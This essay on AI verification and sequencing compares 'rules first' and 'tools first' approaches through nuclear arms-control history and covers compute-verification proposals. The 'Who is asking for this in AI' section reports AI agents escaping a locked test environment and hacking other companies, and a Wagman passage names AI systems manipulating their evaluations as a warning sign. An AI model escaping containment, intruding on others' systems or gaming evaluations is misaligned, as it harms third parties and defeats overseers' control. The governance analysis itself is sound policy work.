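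The two sides never exchanged figures for how many weapons they had at the start, so when Russia said in 2004 that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 per cent, outsiders could not tell how many remained. Sokov and Potter cite an unofficial estimate of almost 22,000 Soviet tactical weapons in 1991, which would leave about 5,500. If the true starting figure was 5,000 higher, another 1,250 would remain. NTI, an American nuclear security group, estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons from service. This is well below Sokov and Potter's figure, though the two estimates may cover different things.

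The governments also disagreed about what they had promised. Some warheads were to go into "central storage", which the United States took to mean sites far from the bases where missiles and aircraft were deployed. Russia took it to mean any store run by a particular department of its defence ministry, and some of those stores were at naval bases. Six months after reporting its 75 per cent cut, Russia said the initiatives no longer bound it, although it seems to have kept dismantling weapons. In 2018 it called them "fully relevant" again.

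The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a 1987 arrangement on missile exports, is another set of promises without inspectors. Its 35 members have agreed to a strong presumption against exporting missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. The MTCR isn't a treaty, and each government applies the guidelines through its own export licences. Its best-known success came in the early 1990s, when Argentina, under American pressure, gave up the Condor II, a missile it was developing with Egypt and Iraq. Argentina joined the regime in 1993.

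The MTCR could do without inspectors because each government was responsible only for controlling its own exporters, which its customs officers and courts could already do. Members mostly did not want these missiles to spread, so refusing a sale served their interests even if another member cheated. American law added sanctions against foreign companies that sold the restricted technology. It is hard to say how much the guidelines achieved by themselves, since Argentina was also short of money and eager for better relations with Washington. Members have also kept considerable discretion. In 2020 the United States decided to treat some large, slow drones as outside the strictest category, which made them easier to sell.

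These cases support some promises about AI more than others. A promise not to sell advanced chips to certain buyers resembles the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The cases offer less support for a promise to hold back one's own most capable models, because it is harder to make up months of missed research than to put a bomber back on alert.

### Baker's expandable system

The most developed version of the rules-first case for AI is Baker's proposal for a verification system that starts incomplete and can be expanded, so even this version depends on checks from the beginning. It is modelled on how governments strengthened nuclear inspections after Iraq's bomb programme was discovered in 1991.

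The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, could strengthen inspections fastest where it already had the power to do so. It found that its existing agreements allowed measures it had never used, such as taking environmental samples and demanding design information earlier, and it could start those at once. Member states could approve some other changes, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote. Widening the scope of inspections required each state to ratify a new agreement, which took years longer, and some states still have not done so.

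Baker concludes that the original inspection agreements were too rigid. Their negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret facilities and report them, and that most countries would struggle to make nuclear fuel on their own. When those assumptions failed, the inspectors lacked the authority to respond.

Baker's proposal covers training on large numbers of specialised chips. The chips would have built-in verification mechanisms, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity, and inspectors would check that these were present and intact. A first version might register only the largest data centres and inspect a sample of them. Companies and governments would learn from it whether inspections leaked secrets or disrupted work, while the stakes were still fairly low. The founding agreement would let a governing body add smaller data centres or new inspection methods without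 renegotiating the whole agreement.

Baker also asks for research into ways of checking chips without exposing the data on them, to be done before or alongside the first system. This is close to the view that tools should come before the rules or alongside them, but Baker would set up the institution before the research had fully succeeded.

### Steps that do not depend on trust

The United States and China took a more modest first step in September 2026, when they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The dialogue is meant to include shared testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Lonergan (2026),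 in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these plans include no verification or enforcement and do not limit either country's AI. She judges them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and accidents less likely to escalate.

Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that each government first name emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. These could grow into formal crisis channels. Each side can check the arrangement for itself, an advantage Xiao does not mention. American officials, for example, can call the number and see whether anybody answers. A promise to report incidents is harder to check, because silence may mean that there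 were no incidents or that somebody is hiding one.

The most grandly worded promise may be the hardest to check. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent described no way to check this, and an outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had weighed an AI system's recommendation or just clicked "approve".

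In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves AI safety for its own security, whatever the other does. The two governments would exchange methods for testing models, choosing those that add far more to safety than to capability. Sheehan expects American officials to learn from detailed conversations whether their Chinese counterparts have thought seriously about a danger. He doesn't expect them to believe Chinese assurances, and he admits that officials who have thought seriously about a danger may still not act on it.

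These proposals support starting early, but they don't all support starting with rules. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, want technical talks without negotiated outcomes, and cite American and Soviet cooperation on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes considering red lines only after gradual confidence-building has restored some trust, which is nearly the reverse of agreeing rules first. Wagman is closer to the rules-first view. Under her pact, the two countries would agree in advance on which work to slow or pause if warning signs appeared. These could include AI systems doing much more AI research by themselves or trying harder to manipulate their evaluations.

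### Whether a weak rule becomes the ceiling

The most serious objection is that a weak early rule may use up the political will for a better one. Politicians announce that they have dealt with the problem, the public loses interest, and the temporary rule becomes permanent.

Whether a weak rule is worth having depends on how long it delays a strong one and how far off the strong one already was. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak rule prevents a fifth of the harm from dangerous AI each year, a strong rule prevents four-fifths, and the strong rule would arrive in five years without the weak one. Over those five years, the weak rule would prevent one full year's worth of harm. But each year of delay to the strong rule would allow an extra three-fifths of a year's harm, so the weak rule is worth having only if the delay is shorter than about 20 months. If the strong rule were 20 years away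 without the weak one, the weak rule could delay it by more than six years and still reduce total harm.

The case for agreeing rules first is strongest for people who think good verification is a long way off. Harack and colleagues estimate that states could verify rules on data centres after five years of serious effort, which seems to strengthen the objection to agreeing rules first. But governments may not make that effort until they have a rule to verify, so if they wait for verification before agreeing rules, the work might never start.

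The 1991 initiatives give the objection some support. Gorbachev had proposed negotiating a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical nuclear weapons, but the United States was not prepared to do so. The Soviet Union soon collapsed, and no such treaty exists today. Ten years later, President George W. Bush used the success of these informal initiatives to argue for cutting long-range weapons without a formal agreement. Vladimir Putin wanted a treaty, and in 2002 they compromised on a very short one, which Sokov and Potter call arguably the least consequential and least verifiable nuclear arms control treaty in history. But the New START treaty of 2010 brought back inspections of long-range weapons.

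The American and Chinese promises on human control have also become broader, but they are no easier to check. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 version, as Bessent described it, covers every major military operation. Two years is too short to conclude that verification will never follow, but nothing so far suggests that it will.

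The ozone treaties, by contrast, became stricter over time. In 1990, three years after the Montreal Protocol was agreed, governments replaced its 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. The protocol required regular scientific reviews and let a two-thirds majority tighten limits on chemicals it already covered, without each country having to ratify the change. Better substitutes and alarming news from Antarctica also helped, but the voting rule let governments act on that news quickly.

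Baker recommends the same kind of flexibility for AI, but notes that nuclear negotiators worried that a power to strengthen inspections could also be used to weaken them. A majority vote is useful in a treaty with dozens of members, but in an agreement between only the United States and China, each could veto every expansion. They would have to settle the later steps at the start, for example by agreeing that inspections will extend to smaller data centres on a fixed date unless both governments decide otherwise.

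## The case for building the measurement tools first or alongside

Governments have paid for measurement tools before there was a rule to police, although people who want rules first say that nobody does. By 1970 the United States had spent about $450 million on research into detecting underground nuclear explosions, which no treaty then banned. Part of the money went on 125 seismic stations in more than 60 countries, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna's history of the Norwegian institute that ran some of the most sensitive instruments. The United States also had a second reason to pay, because the same instruments recorded Soviet weapons tests.

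Supporters of building the tools first argue that the technical work takes years, so governments that start only when they want an agreement will have no tools to verify compliance. They also argue that experts can agree more easily on what an instrument can detect before their governments have taken positions that depend on the answer.

The early test ban talks show how hard it becomes to develop measurement tools once positions have formed. In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and sketched a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring stations, which was never built. They expected it to identify 90 per cent of underground events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT). Inspectors would have to investigate the rest. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that the Soviets estimated 20 such events a year and the Americans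 100. Neither number was politically neutral, because every unexplained event could lead to an inspection on Soviet soil.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Experts met again in Geneva in July 1973. Two Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left convinced that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. Sweden proposed a standing group instead, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Over the next few sessions it drew members from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, both Germanies, India and Pakistan, and China was taking part by 1986. The group was to specify the monitoring stations, the links between them and the centres that would analyse the data, while diplomats dealt with whether to ban tests.

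The group delivered its first design in March 1978. More than 50 observatories would send a short summary of every signal they picked up, giving its arrival time, strength and frequency, and would send the full recording only on request. This suited the telex lines of the day, which carried about 80 bits a second, so a single megabyte would have taken more than a day to send. The group had deliberately designed a system that governments could set up at short notice, and its outline became the basis of the one now in use.

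Three worldwide trials followed. In the first, from 15 October to 14 December 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries sent summaries to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The exchange worked, but the countries' equipment and procedures needed more standardising.

The second trial ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991, with 60 stations in 34 countries. The stations now sent full recordings as well, and a fourth centre opened in Canberra. Each centre analysed the data, and the centres took turns merging the results into one list. The experience persuaded the group that the final system should have a single centre. This had been a political question in 1977, when the Soviet Union wanted more than one international centre and the United States wanted the group's report to list several options so that it would not be committed to any. Seven weeks of shared work gave everyone a practical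 reason to settle it, although by 1991 the Cold War was ending and Moscow may simply have cared less.

The third trial began on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were already negotiating the treaty, and tested the whole system at once. The single centre, in Arlington, had about 50 staff and cost around $30 million a year, most of it American money. Ringdal (1996) reported in *Monitoring a CTBT* that 45 countries supplied data in the first year from 42 primary stations, which transmitted continuously, and 85 auxiliary stations, which sent data on request. The centre handled the volume of data, and in regions with enough stations the network detected events about as well as theory predicted.

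But coverage was uneven, and recruiting countries took much longer than expected. The network also needed a lot more calibration before it could locate events on every continent to within 1,000 square kilometres (a circle with a radius of about 18 kilometres). The treaty later made this the largest area inspectors are allowed to search, so if the network locates an explosion less precisely, they could search the wrong area.

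Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for all of its 20 years and Console was a member, so both had reason to be proud of it, but the negotiating record supports them. Negotiators began work in early 1994 and had a text by August 1996. They took most of their 50 primary seismic stations from the third trial and adopted its design for a data centre, and the United States later gave the software to the treaty's organisation in Vienna. They also considered satellites, optical sensors and detectors of electromagnetic pulses, but left them all out. No broad group of countries had ever jointly tested these, and the cost of the satellites also counted against them.

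It is harder to argue that the tools brought the treaty about. In 1978 the group had a design that governments could have built, but serious negotiations began only 16 years later. By then the Cold War had ended, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had stopped testing. China was still testing in July 1996, weeks before the text was complete. The technical work let governments finish a treaty in under three years once they wanted one.

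### A tested system and a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 particular countries have ratified it. Many negotiators had expected a simpler rule, like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed ratification by any 65 countries. As the test-ban talks neared their end, that convention was approaching 65 ratifications without the two countries that had the most chemical weapons. To avoid a similar outcome, the negotiators required ratification by every conference member with nuclear reactors. Ringdal and colleagues observe that this lets many states individually block the treaty from taking effect.

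India objected to the rule and also wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament. It blocked agreement in Geneva, where decisions needed consensus, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th country to ratify, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), but Tonga is not one of the 44 countries that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. The treaty still needs ratification by nine of the 44: the United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

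The sensors already operate even though the treaty is not in force, and the only countries known to have tested since 1996 are India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had signed. But on-site inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force. This became a practical problem in late 2025, when President Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia also threatened to resume testing. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, maintains that every signatory is complying. If the treaty were in force, a government that doubted this could request an inspection, which 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council would have to approve.

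The best-prepared verification system in arms control was built for a rule that, after 30 years, is still not legally in force. Supporters of building the tools first can fairly answer that states have mostly followed the rule, and that nobody would know this without the sensors.

### Who is asking for this in AI

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures within a day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days after that, including those of Dario Amodei, the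 head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

In the request Willison quotes, the signatories asked Washington to back international work on technical and institutional ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown now. This is about as pure a tools-first position as anyone has taken on AI, and it probably helped the statement gather support, since people who disagree about whether to slow down can agree that the option would be useful.

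The Safe AI Forum, a group that brings Chinese and Western specialists together, published the joint paper by Shih and eleven colleagues on 24 November. They describe three complementary approaches to verification. Roughly, oversight-based verification relies on people who inspect and audit, proof-based verification on mathematical evidence about what a computer did, and infrastructure-based verification on chips and data centres built so that outsiders can check them. They also consider how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust, since if one side invents a device alone, the other can't be sure what else it records. They are cautious about timing, saying that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research, testing, and talks with public authorities and industry.

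A similar view has appeared independently in China. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, argues that tamper-evident records and cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing the model's weights or data.

The best-known estimate comes from Harack and colleagues at Oxford, who conclude that states could probably verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) estimates that it would take "a few years of intense effort" to build a system that could be scaled up and would still protect highly sensitive work. For less sensitive computations, some recent Nvidia chips already allow limited checks.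 Both estimates count from when serious work begins. If it begins in January 2027 and takes four years, the system will be ready at the beginning of 2031, and each year of delay in starting pushes that date back by a year.

Engineers who build these tools don't yet know what the AI rule will be. The seismologists had an easier task, because everybody in Geneva knew long before there was a treaty that the rule would be, at least in outline, a ban on nuclear explosions. Amodo, an engineering firm that sells this kind of work and so has an interest in the field growing, admits that it needs companies and governments to say which claims matter most. Some of its tools are useful for several rules, but others can check only one. A team could spend three years perfecting a way to show that a cluster is not training a model, and then find that governments want to limit what finished models do. This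 is a good reason to develop tools alongside the rules rather than entirely before them.

### Inspectors in place of instruments

The case for waiting is weaker than the Oxford estimates suggest, because governments can often make up for immature technology by letting inspectors in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes this its central point, while accepting that most of the methods it reviews need years of research. For example, two governments might want to know where each other's AI chips are. Chips that report their own location and resist tampering would need better chip security than exists now, but the governments could start at once with a cruder method, sending people to the data centres to count the chips and install security cameras.

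Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower protection to work well, and neither needs new hardware. In their view, governments mainly lack political will.

The Oxford group points out that an inspector standing in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools. To find out whether a cluster is training a forbidden model, the inspector would need to see code and data, or at least detailed records, which are the secrets companies and governments least want to share. Daley adds that even routine records, such as a list of when chips were busy or broken, can reveal how fast a laboratory runs its experiments.

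This suggests that governments that want a rule about the number or location of chips have no technical reason to wait. If they want a rule about what the chips do, they can disclose their code now or fund research that would let them disclose less later. Better technology makes inspection easier to accept politically, which is the strongest reason to fund it early, even if the first agreement relies on human inspectors. Scher and Thiergart list the work that has to start soonest, including tamper-resistant processors that sit beside AI chips, data centres that both sides trust, and a record of where existing chips have gone. The record is urgent because inspectors can't count chips that disappeared before anyone was tracking them.

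### Who decides what is enough

The tools-first view depends on the tools becoming good enough at some point. Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification, gives a reason to doubt that such a point exists. In Daley's summary of her work, technical evidence limits the plausible range for how much verification is enough, because instruments have known detection limits and cheating has drawbacks. Within that range, politicians choose how much risk to accept. Opponents of an agreement can therefore always ask for more verification without saying anything false.

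The monitoring network that experts proposed in 1958 for a nuclear test ban would have identified most events of five kilotons. The one that governments later built is designed to detect events of about one kiloton and can detect smaller ones in many places. Yet when the US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, opponents still argued that a country could cheat by hiding small or muffled tests. They also worried that American warheads might become unreliable without testing, so better sensors alone would not have persuaded them.

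The negotiators made the treaty easier to attack by banning every nuclear explosion, however small. Every monitoring network will miss explosions that are small enough, so none will satisfy someone who insists on catching every breach. A ban only on explosions above one kiloton would have been easier to verify, but it would have allowed smaller tests.

The same argument will arise over AI. A team might show that its system catches a hidden training run of 10²⁶ calculations nine times out of ten. Critics will reply that a cheat could stop at 10²⁵, divide the run among several companies, or use a more efficient method, all of which are real possibilities. Daley expects some such objections to expose true defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements", though it may be hard to tell the two apart.

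He also thinks that better tools can make agreement harder. A government worried about spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand a higher standard of verification. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the worry about spying. Better analysis also means that more secrets can be extracted from the data inspectors do get.

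Daley proposes agreeing before the tests on how the imagined cheat would behave, disclosing who is paying for the work, having independent teams repeat it, and publishing the margins of error. These steps would make it more embarrassing to invent a new requirement at the last moment, but would not prevent anyone from doing so. Gallagher's point is strongest against the strict version of the tools-first view, in which no rule can be agreed until the tools are adequate, because anyone who can think of another way to cheat could then block a rule. If negotiators write down the required detection rate while engineers are still developing the tools, opponents have less room to change it.

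Governments also might not use the tools once they had them. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, thinks that talk of an inevitable AI arms race partly reflects the lack of reliable verification. But Cankaya reports no clear consensus on how much a ready-to-use system would change political decisions. The treaty talks came 16 years after the seismologists' first design, which is a reason to doubt that governments would act on the tools.

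### Months or decades

Daley wants joint testing to build a shared technical baseline before governments harden their positions, and he cites the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that it can work. He also says AI cannot wait 20 years, and that the group worked within an established arms control system. He proposes short cycles that the parties can revise, perhaps starting with separate national or unofficial exercises.

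The seismic programme's 20 years are a poor guide to how long the technical work has to take. Its first two worldwide trials lasted 110 days in total. Negotiators had little shared experience when they turned to other ways of detecting a test, such as sensors for sound waves in the air and the ocean. They set up an expert group late in 1994, and about a year later it had broadly agreed on the networks for both kinds of sensor, though it had the seismic data centre as a model.

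In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measure nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and they had done so by the following September. This Joint Verification Experiment helped them settle how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which both had signed but neither had ratified. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage calls for similar high-profile pilots for AI, starting with companies and perhaps extending to military systems later.

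Small pilots already exist. Amodo is building one that runs on a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats parts of a declared computation to see whether the results match. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

But seismologists had a great advantage because earthquakes let them practise constantly without anyone setting off a bomb. A typical observatory recorded ten or more a day, and the data were not very secret. AI has no natural supply of harmless events that look like violations, so somebody has to stage them, and staged violations include only the tricks their designers thought of. Real workloads would be better practice, but the companies that own them guard them closely.

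Some parts of verification also can't be sped up much. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant add-on for existing chips in under two years, but someone would then have to fit it to the chips already in use. Ringdal and colleagues credit part of their third trial's success to trust that had grown within the group over many years.

China's side of a joint programme may also be slow to organise. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies have a stake in AI safety, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The paper projects that any arrangement between the two countries will take at least one to two years.

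A joint trial on a few racks of chips, in which each side tries to fool the other's instruments, looks feasible within a year if both governments want it. It would give them a first measured detection rate to debate. Methods for checking what happens inside working data centres when a state is determined to cheat will probably take several more years to develop. Anyone drafting a rule that depends on those methods would have to set out what inspectors do until then.

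## How nuclear verification improved, and what was missed in the meantime

Nuclear arms control began with crude checks and later gained much better ones, and people who want rules first often cite this. But governments took between 15 and 27 years to get from the first rules to strong checks, and several countries used that time to work secretly on nuclear weapons. Inspections of civilian nuclear sites, limits on American and Soviet missiles, and bans on nuclear tests each have a separate history.

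### Inspectors with a list

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for "effective enforceable safeguards" against the military use of atomic energy. They admitted in the same declaration that no safeguards were guaranteed to stop a country bent on aggression from making atomic weapons. "Safeguards" now means the accounting and inspections used to check whether a country is using its nuclear material peacefully.

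Some countries that sold reactors or uranium did the first inspections themselves, sending people to see how buyers used what they had bought, as Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) recount in *The IAEA’s Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Verification Mechanism*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gradually took over this work. It wrote its first procedures in 1959 for one Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium. Its first general system, in 1961, covered only reactors below 100 megawatts. A country could legally keep other nuclear material without letting inspectors see it.

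The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) closed that gap on paper. Members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. When the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, they left the article on safeguards blank. The final text of 1968 only outlined the safeguards, so when the treaty took effect in March 1970, nobody had settled what the inspectors would do. A committee of nearly 50 countries worked that out in 82 meetings over the following year. The NPT is a clear case of agreeing on a rule before working out how to verify it, although the IAEA already had a decade of practice at single sites.

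Under the resulting "comprehensive" system, a country reports its nuclear sites and the material at each one. Operators keep accounts of what comes in and goes out. Inspectors count and weigh items, take samples, fit seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the accounts. According to Baker, they aim for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of noticing if somebody removes enough of the most sensitive material for one bomb. The IAEA puts that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a bomb might need only half as much, or even an eighth.

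Those are good odds, but they applied only to sites on the country's own list. The negotiators had rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to material the country reported, so the IAEA could in principle demand a "special inspection" somewhere else. But it had no procedure for finding secret sites, so it didn't know where to demand one. Baker reports two further explanations from experts for this gap: the negotiators thought governments would never accept searches of suspicious places, and they knew of no good way to find such places anyway.

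### Iraq's clean report

Iraq had been a member of the NPT since 1969. Thome (1992), who served on the IAEA team that went into Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, explains that until then the agency knew only what it learned from visiting the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Iraq carried out part of its secret weapons programme at that centre. Some of the work went on in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history of the later reforms. Baute (2004), who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* that the international community had thought the old approach adequate, while Iraq's programme escaped detection for a decade.

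On 4 December 1990, shortly before the discovery, the British foreign office minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that IAEA inspectors had just accounted for all the material under safeguards in Iraq (Hansard (1990)). A coalition was then preparing to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. A week later a member of Parliament asked whether the government would seek a report on how reliable that inspection was. Hogg said no, because "we have confidence in the IAEA's safeguards inspection procedures" (Hansard (1990)). By November 1991 he had told Parliament that "we now know that Iraq circumvented IAEA safeguards" (Hansard (1991)).

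The IAEA's announcement seems to have been accurate, because it covered only material under safeguards and Iraq had not yet taken any of that for a bomb. But Iraqi officials later admitted that they intended to divert all their highly enriched uranium once the November inspection was over, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Iraq had almost 14 kilograms of uranium enriched to 50 per cent and a little over 12 kilograms enriched to 93 per cent. Together these contained roughly 18 kilograms of uranium-235, less than the 25 kilograms on which the inspectors based their targets. Baker's statement that no country has tried to divert a bomb's worth from an inspected site is therefore only narrowly true.

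Hogg's answer is good evidence of misplaced trust, and he turned down an easy precaution because of it. It's harder to argue that Britain became less wary of Iraq, since it was weeks away from fighting a war there. Not every government had believed the inspectors, either. Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981 even though it was under safeguards. A more damaging possibility is that Western officials approved sales of equipment to Iraq during the 1980s because its inspection reports were clean. Export licence files could show whether this happened.

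### What changed after 1991

After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, but the work was still slow. The IAEA began with a team of three professionals. The Council expected them to remove or destroy Iraq's forbidden nuclear equipment within 45 days, but Baute says it took until early 1994. Swabs that picked up tiny uranium particles were one of the most useful tools. Iraq handed over many of its remaining documents only in August 1995, after the official who had supervised the weapons programmes left the country.

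Elsewhere the agency first used the powers it had neglected, then asked governments for new ones. These became the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that each country can choose to adopt. Countries that adopt it must also report places that hold no nuclear material, such as workshops that make centrifuges for enriching uranium. Inspectors can visit many more sites at 24 hours' notice and take swabs almost anywhere. Carlson and colleagues report that by 2020 the protocol was in force in 54 of the 63 countries that had both a comprehensive agreement and nuclear facilities.

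The agency also changed how it described its results, which may have reduced false confidence nearly as much as the swabs did. In its annual statement for 1986, when Iraq's programme was well under way, it gave a single conclusion for all countries, that it was reasonable to think material under safeguards had stayed in peaceful use. Since 2003 the IAEA has grouped countries in the statement by what inspectors were able to check, so readers can at least see where the checks are weak. A country must have an Additional Protocol, and the agency must have finished looking for hidden activities there, before the agency will say that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. For 2021 it was still looking in 60 of the 132 countries with the protocol in force.

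Other countries besides Iraq benefited from the old gap. Iran, Libya and Syria built secret facilities while they were under comprehensive agreements, and inspectors missed Yugoslav research and South Korean purchases that were meant to lead to weapons. Some of this happened after 1997, because the stronger system applied only to countries that accepted it. Even in those countries, the IAEA has no thorough method of its own for finding secret sites and depends heavily on tips from intelligence agencies. A false self-report can still be useful when it conflicts with other records. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration.

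The older system had one striking success. When inspectors first went into North Korea in 1992, they found that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993, and North Korea refused. It left the NPT a decade later and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had given other governments years of warning, but those governments could not agree on a response that worked.

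### From satellites to counting warheads

The first American and Soviet limits, in 1972, were verified only by national technical means, such as satellites. SALT I capped the launchers for long-range missiles, and a companion treaty capped missile defences. The Soviet Union rejected inspections because it regarded them as a cover for spying, but each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

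Satellites were good at finding large objects. In 1983 American analysts spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the missile-defence treaty did not allow one, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the breach. But satellite photographs can't show how many warheads are on a missile inside a silo or how many spare missiles are in a warehouse. That is how the Soviet build-up Senator Wallop complained about fitted within SALT I's limit on launchers.

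Inspections began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them, and each sent inspectors to check the other's list. Each could also post up to 30 monitors outside a missile plant in the other country. The monitors lived nearby and measured or X-rayed anything leaving the plant that was large enough to hold a banned missile.

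The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so engineers developed a detector to tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. This supports the claim that a rule creates demand for the tools to check it, since nobody would have needed a quick way to distinguish the two missiles on another country's territory if the treaty had not banned one of them.

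The ban was also easier to verify because it was total. A single banned missile anywhere was a breach, whereas under a treaty that allows some missiles, inspectors have to count them. The two countries took on that harder task for long-range weapons in START I, which they signed in 1991 and brought into force in 1994. They did so only after trying inspections on the less sensitive intermediate-range missiles.

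All these treaties relied on detailed lists combined with spot checks. When a government reports what is at each base, one visit can expose a false count, whereas disproving a national total requires knowing about many bases. New START, which replaced START I in 2011, allowed ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, and at a missile base the inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. If a country had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, inspectors who used all ten visits to check randomly chosen missiles would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year, and an 88 per cent chance within two years.

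Adding checks did not always improve verification. New START dropped the monitors outside factories, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful. It kept an exchange of missile flight-test data that the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, considered unnecessary for checking compliance. Some senators remembered the data as central to START's success and were determined to keep receiving it.

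Baker knows of only one allegation of a serious secret breach of the INF Treaty, START I or New START. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, since it found the missile. But the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty specified, so the case is better evidence for American intelligence than for inspections. It may also be a reason not to set an end date for inspections under a permanent ban.

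### How New START lapsed

New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, as the American newspaper The Republic reported. Russia formally barred them in August 2022. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine, and in June the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), *Governing dual-use technologies*). Both governments said they would still keep to the treaty's numerical limits, including the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

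Washington soon became less sure that Russia was complying. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the American compliance report for 2024, which stated that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number". Inspectors might have resolved this by opening a few missiles. Without them, a rule that both sides claimed to follow became a source of suspicion, though nobody alleged a large breach.

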